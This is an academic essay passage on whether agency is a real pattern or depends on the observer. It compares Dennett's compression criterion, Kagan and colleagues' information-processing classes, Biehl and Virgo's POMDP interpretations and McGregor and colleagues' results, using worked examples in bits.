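Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defends a position between treating agency as an objective fact, like having a virus, and treating it as a matter of interpretation, like having talent. He prints six pictures of 900 dots, all made from the same row of five black bars but with different amounts of random noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. The alternative is to send a short description of the bars and a list of the wrong dots. If one dot in a hundred is wrong, the list takes about 73 bits. If a quarter are wrong, it takes about 730. If half are wrong, it takes all 900, so describing the bars saves nothing, even though the same program drew the picture.

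For Dennett, a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". If the dots in an image form bars, someone who saw the dots as a string of digits would probably miss the bars, but they would still be there. In *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, Gładziejewski (2025) argues that human learning extracts such patterns from what we sense.

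To show how this applies to agents, Dennett uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that a single rule switches on or off at each step. In principle, someone could build a chess computer out of perhaps ten trillion of these cells. An observer with enough computing power could predict every move with certainty by applying the rule to each cell. The rest of us could predict most moves, with some risk of error, by asking what a good player would do.

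Dennett's Martians can predict us from physics alone, so they don't need to treat us as believers. *The intentional stance* discusses the worry that we therefore have beliefs only for observers who share our intellectual limits. By Dennett's criterion, the Martians would still be missing a real pattern, because a short description of our behaviour exists whether or not they need it.

The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the observer's computing power, but the standard for being real is low. A description only has to be shorter than a dot-by-dot list, which is like having to do better than random guessing, and the black bars meet that standard without being agents. If the baseline is the Martian's physics instead, the goal of winning at chess saves no bits, because anyone who knows the state of every cell and can apply the rule fast enough can already predict the next move. The goal does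 save bits for an observer who knows only the position on the chessboard, however fast that observer can calculate.

The same data can also contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines two people betting on what comes next. Jones uses a simple pattern that is often wrong, and Brown uses a complicated one that is wrong less often. Suppose Jones's pattern takes 30 bits to state and fails in a quarter of cases, while Brown's takes 300 bits and fails in a twentieth. Jones's total description is shorter for the first 514 cases, and Brown's is shorter after that. But Jones can answer that his pattern takes less work to use, so he can place more bets and get just as rich.

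Description length can't settle every such dispute. Suppose Brown and Jones have different accounts of what a woman believes and wants. The accounts are equally long and fail equally often, but on different occasions, and they may disagree about a momentous decision. Dennett thinks that no deeper fact need make one of them right, and that the choice is then up to the observer. He contrasts this with the view of the philosopher Donald Davidson, who compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius. Those scales never lead to different predictions, but Brown's and Jones's accounts sometimes do.

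*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes the stricter criterion that if a physical system really has a pattern, a short program should be able to interpret the system as having it. If chess games were played out on a Game of Life grid, one program could read the moves of every game off the grid. To read a chess game into the vibrations of a rock, we would need a list that assigned a move to each vibration, and the list would be as long as the game.

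### Looking for agency inside the system

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, complain that frame-dependence makes agency a property of someone's perspective, so it could no longer be an objective feature of a system. They also distrust behaviour as evidence, because very different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. They therefore sort systems by how they process information. A Class I system simply reacts to its present input. A Class II system also has a memory, but it always follows the same rule. In a Class III system the rule itself changes in response to the system's own outputs. If *T* is the rule, *R* the output and *G* the way the rule changes, then, leaving out random noise,

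*R*ₜ = *T*ₜ(input) and *T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ).

Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

A simulation of two electrical components, one with only a memory and one that also adjusted its own sensitivity, showed that we can measure the difference between them. Each received a signal that sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second. The strength with which the output followed the input, calculated over successive four-second windows, settled at a constant value for the component with only a memory but kept changing for the other.

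But the classes also depend on how we describe the system. Suppose a thermostat lowers its threshold by a tenth of a degree whenever it turns the boiler on, and raises it by a tenth whenever it turns the boiler off. If we treat the threshold as part of the rule, the thermostat changes its own rule and belongs in Class III. We can also treat the threshold as a number in the thermostat's memory. The rule is then always the same, "compare the reading with the stored number, then adjust the number", and the thermostat belongs in Class II. We can redescribe any Class III system as Class II in this way, because *G* never changes. Kagan and colleagues' examples are inconsistent on this point. They put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although a bang-bang thermostat is one that switches fully on or off.

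Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, look instead for a loop inside the system, in which the system compresses its own detailed state into a few summary variables that in turn constrain the details. For example, the bacterium *E. coli* responds to a rise in temperature by turning down its genes for respiration, in anticipation of a fall in oxygen. Horibe and Suzuki count a bacterium as a minimal agent, but they exclude the Watt governor, which compresses nothing, and language models, which have the loop but get their objectives from outside.

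This account still involves an observer, because Horibe and Suzuki also require a lasting gap between the system's own dynamics and an observer's model of it. They describe the gap as a difference in organisation, which a model that predicted the system perfectly wouldn't necessarily close. But then two systems that work in exactly the same way could get different verdicts because only one of them had a designer.

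### Beliefs that only have to be consistent

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume that we already know how a system works internally. They ask whether we can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs, not which description predicts best. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses actions to earn rewards without being able to see the true state of the world.

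To interpret a machine as solving such a problem, we invent a world with hidden states, probabilities for what happens in it after each action, and a reward for each action in each hidden state. We also need a map ψ, which assigns a set of beliefs about the hidden state to each internal state *m* of the machine. The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions:

- Whenever an input takes the machine from state *m* to state *m*′, ψ(*m*′) is what Bayes' rule gives if we start from ψ(*m*) and take account of the machine's action and the input. (Inputs that are impossible in the invented world don't count.)
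- In every state *m*, the machine's output is the best action for someone who has the beliefs ψ(*m*) and wants as much reward as possible over time.

Biehl and Virgo propose to call the machine together with such an interpretation an agent.

A simple example is a subject that always goes to the light. It has two internal states, L and R. A light on the left puts it in L and it goes left, while a light on the right puts it in R and it goes right. Food appears on a random side each time, and the light is on the same side as the food 80 per cent of the time. We interpret L as the belief that the food is on the left with probability 0.8, and R as the same belief about the right. The subject then meets both conditions. After a light on the left, Bayes' rule gives exactly 0.8 for the left, whatever happened earlier, and going left is the best way to get the food.

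Some interpretations fail. For example, if the food in the invented world always stayed in the same place, a second light on the left should raise the belief from 0.8 to 0.94, but the subject would still be in state L, which we interpreted as a belief of 0.8.

Biehl and Virgo stress that beliefs can be consistent without being correct. If we move the real food to the unlit side and the subject keeps going to the light, we can still interpret it as a food-seeker with a false belief about lights. In our combined test, a subject that nearly always went to the light in this situation scored −146 bits. An equally consistent interpretation is that the subject wants to avoid the food and believes that the light is usually on the opposite side from it.

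If a machine's present state and input together determine its next state, we can always construct an empty interpretation of it. We invent a world that copies the machine's own workings, with inputs arriving at random, and assume that the machine always knows its state. We then reward whatever output the machine gives in each state. This interpretation always meets both conditions, so consistency alone doesn't prevent over-attribution.

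McGregor and colleagues study behaviour without looking inside the system, and prove that every system has at least a trivial interpretation of this kind. For example, if success is impossible in the invented environment, nothing can do better than the system. They also consider a stricter requirement, that the system's behaviour be the *only* optimal one for some goal and environment. They prove that all deterministic systems, including the rock, meet this requirement and no others do. A system that acts at random can't meet it because its policy is a mixture of deterministic ones. If the mixture is optimal, so is each policy in it, so the mixture isn't the only optimal one.

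The stricter requirement therefore admits the rock and excludes a poker player who bluffs at random.

The result changes if we compare a system only with others that share its limitations. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* uses a version of the absent-minded driver, a classic puzzle about deciding without a memory. In a simple case, the driver has to take the second exit to get home but can't remember whether he has passed the first. He leaves too early if he always takes an exit when he sees one, and misses both if he never does. Tossing a coin at each exit gets him home a quarter of the time, and no other policy does as well for a driver without a memory. McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits like this could help us identify the more useful interpretations.

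McGregor and colleagues also show how hard it is to separate beliefs from goals. Suppose an agent wants to succeed at least once. With probability 0.9 it succeeds at the first step and enters room X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it enters room Y, where action B would bring its first. It can't tell which room it is in or whether it has succeeded. It should choose B, because it has nothing left to gain in room X. One observer might say that the agent is certain it is in Y. Another might say that it thinks X is nine times as likely but doesn't care about succeeding twice. McGregor and colleagues prove that both kinds of interpretation are always available for an agent with no limits on memory or other resources.

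### Fixing the choices

We can try to treat agency like speed. A car's speed depends on the frame, but its speed relative to the road is a fact, whatever anyone thinks about it. Suppose two observers agree on the boundary, the rival model, the description language and the interventions. If they score the same two models on the same record, they will get the same gain, even if one of them finds the agent model implausible. Changing any of those four choices can change the gain, as our earlier examples illustrate.

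| What changes | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Around the firm: saves 48 bits | Around each salesperson: saves 41 bits |
| Rival to "the mouse wants cheese" | Random guessing: gains 0.28 bits per choice | Following the smell: gains nothing |
| Language for the thermostat | Ordinary: device leads by 15 bits | Heating engineer's: agent leads by 6 bits |
| Intervention on a food-seeker | None: device leads by 10 bits | Food moved: agent leads by 126 bits |

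We also need to set a limit on how much computation the models may use. Without one, the Martian's physics is allowed as a competing model, and an observer who knows the position of every particle could not improve on its predictions by attributing a goal to the system.

In the maze with twenty destinations, the goal description was 3,260 bits shorter than the table of moves, so it would still be shorter in a language that added 300 bits to it. But the whole advantage would disappear if programs that contain a planner counted as devices. For most purposes, then, the observer's choice of rival description matters more than the choice of language.

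Abel and colleagues could accept all this and still say that agency is relative, because nothing in the system determines which frame to use. Dennett could accept it too, but would point out that two accounts of Ella might have equal gains. McGregor and colleagues don't regard the mechanical and goal descriptions as competing hypotheses, so for them a low gain wouldn't rule out a goal description.

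Kagan and colleagues would object more strongly, because their condition concerns what happens inside the system and the gain measures its behaviour. A Go network with fixed weights could have a large gain without changing its rule. Horibe and Suzuki would want to know where the goal came from, which a score of present behaviour cannot show.

Dennett also discusses a deeper objection from Richard Rorty, who held that the patterns exist only in the eyes of the beholders. On Dennett's reading, Rorty would say that people find talk of beliefs and desires successful partly because they encourage each other to think so. Dennett answers that astrology has loyal followers too, but people have got rich only by selling its patterns, never by betting on them. Testing whether a pattern predicts new data is a bet of the same kind.

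Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that match them. From his point of view, the edited routes in the Sokoban network would be better evidence than any number of bits gained by predicting its moves.
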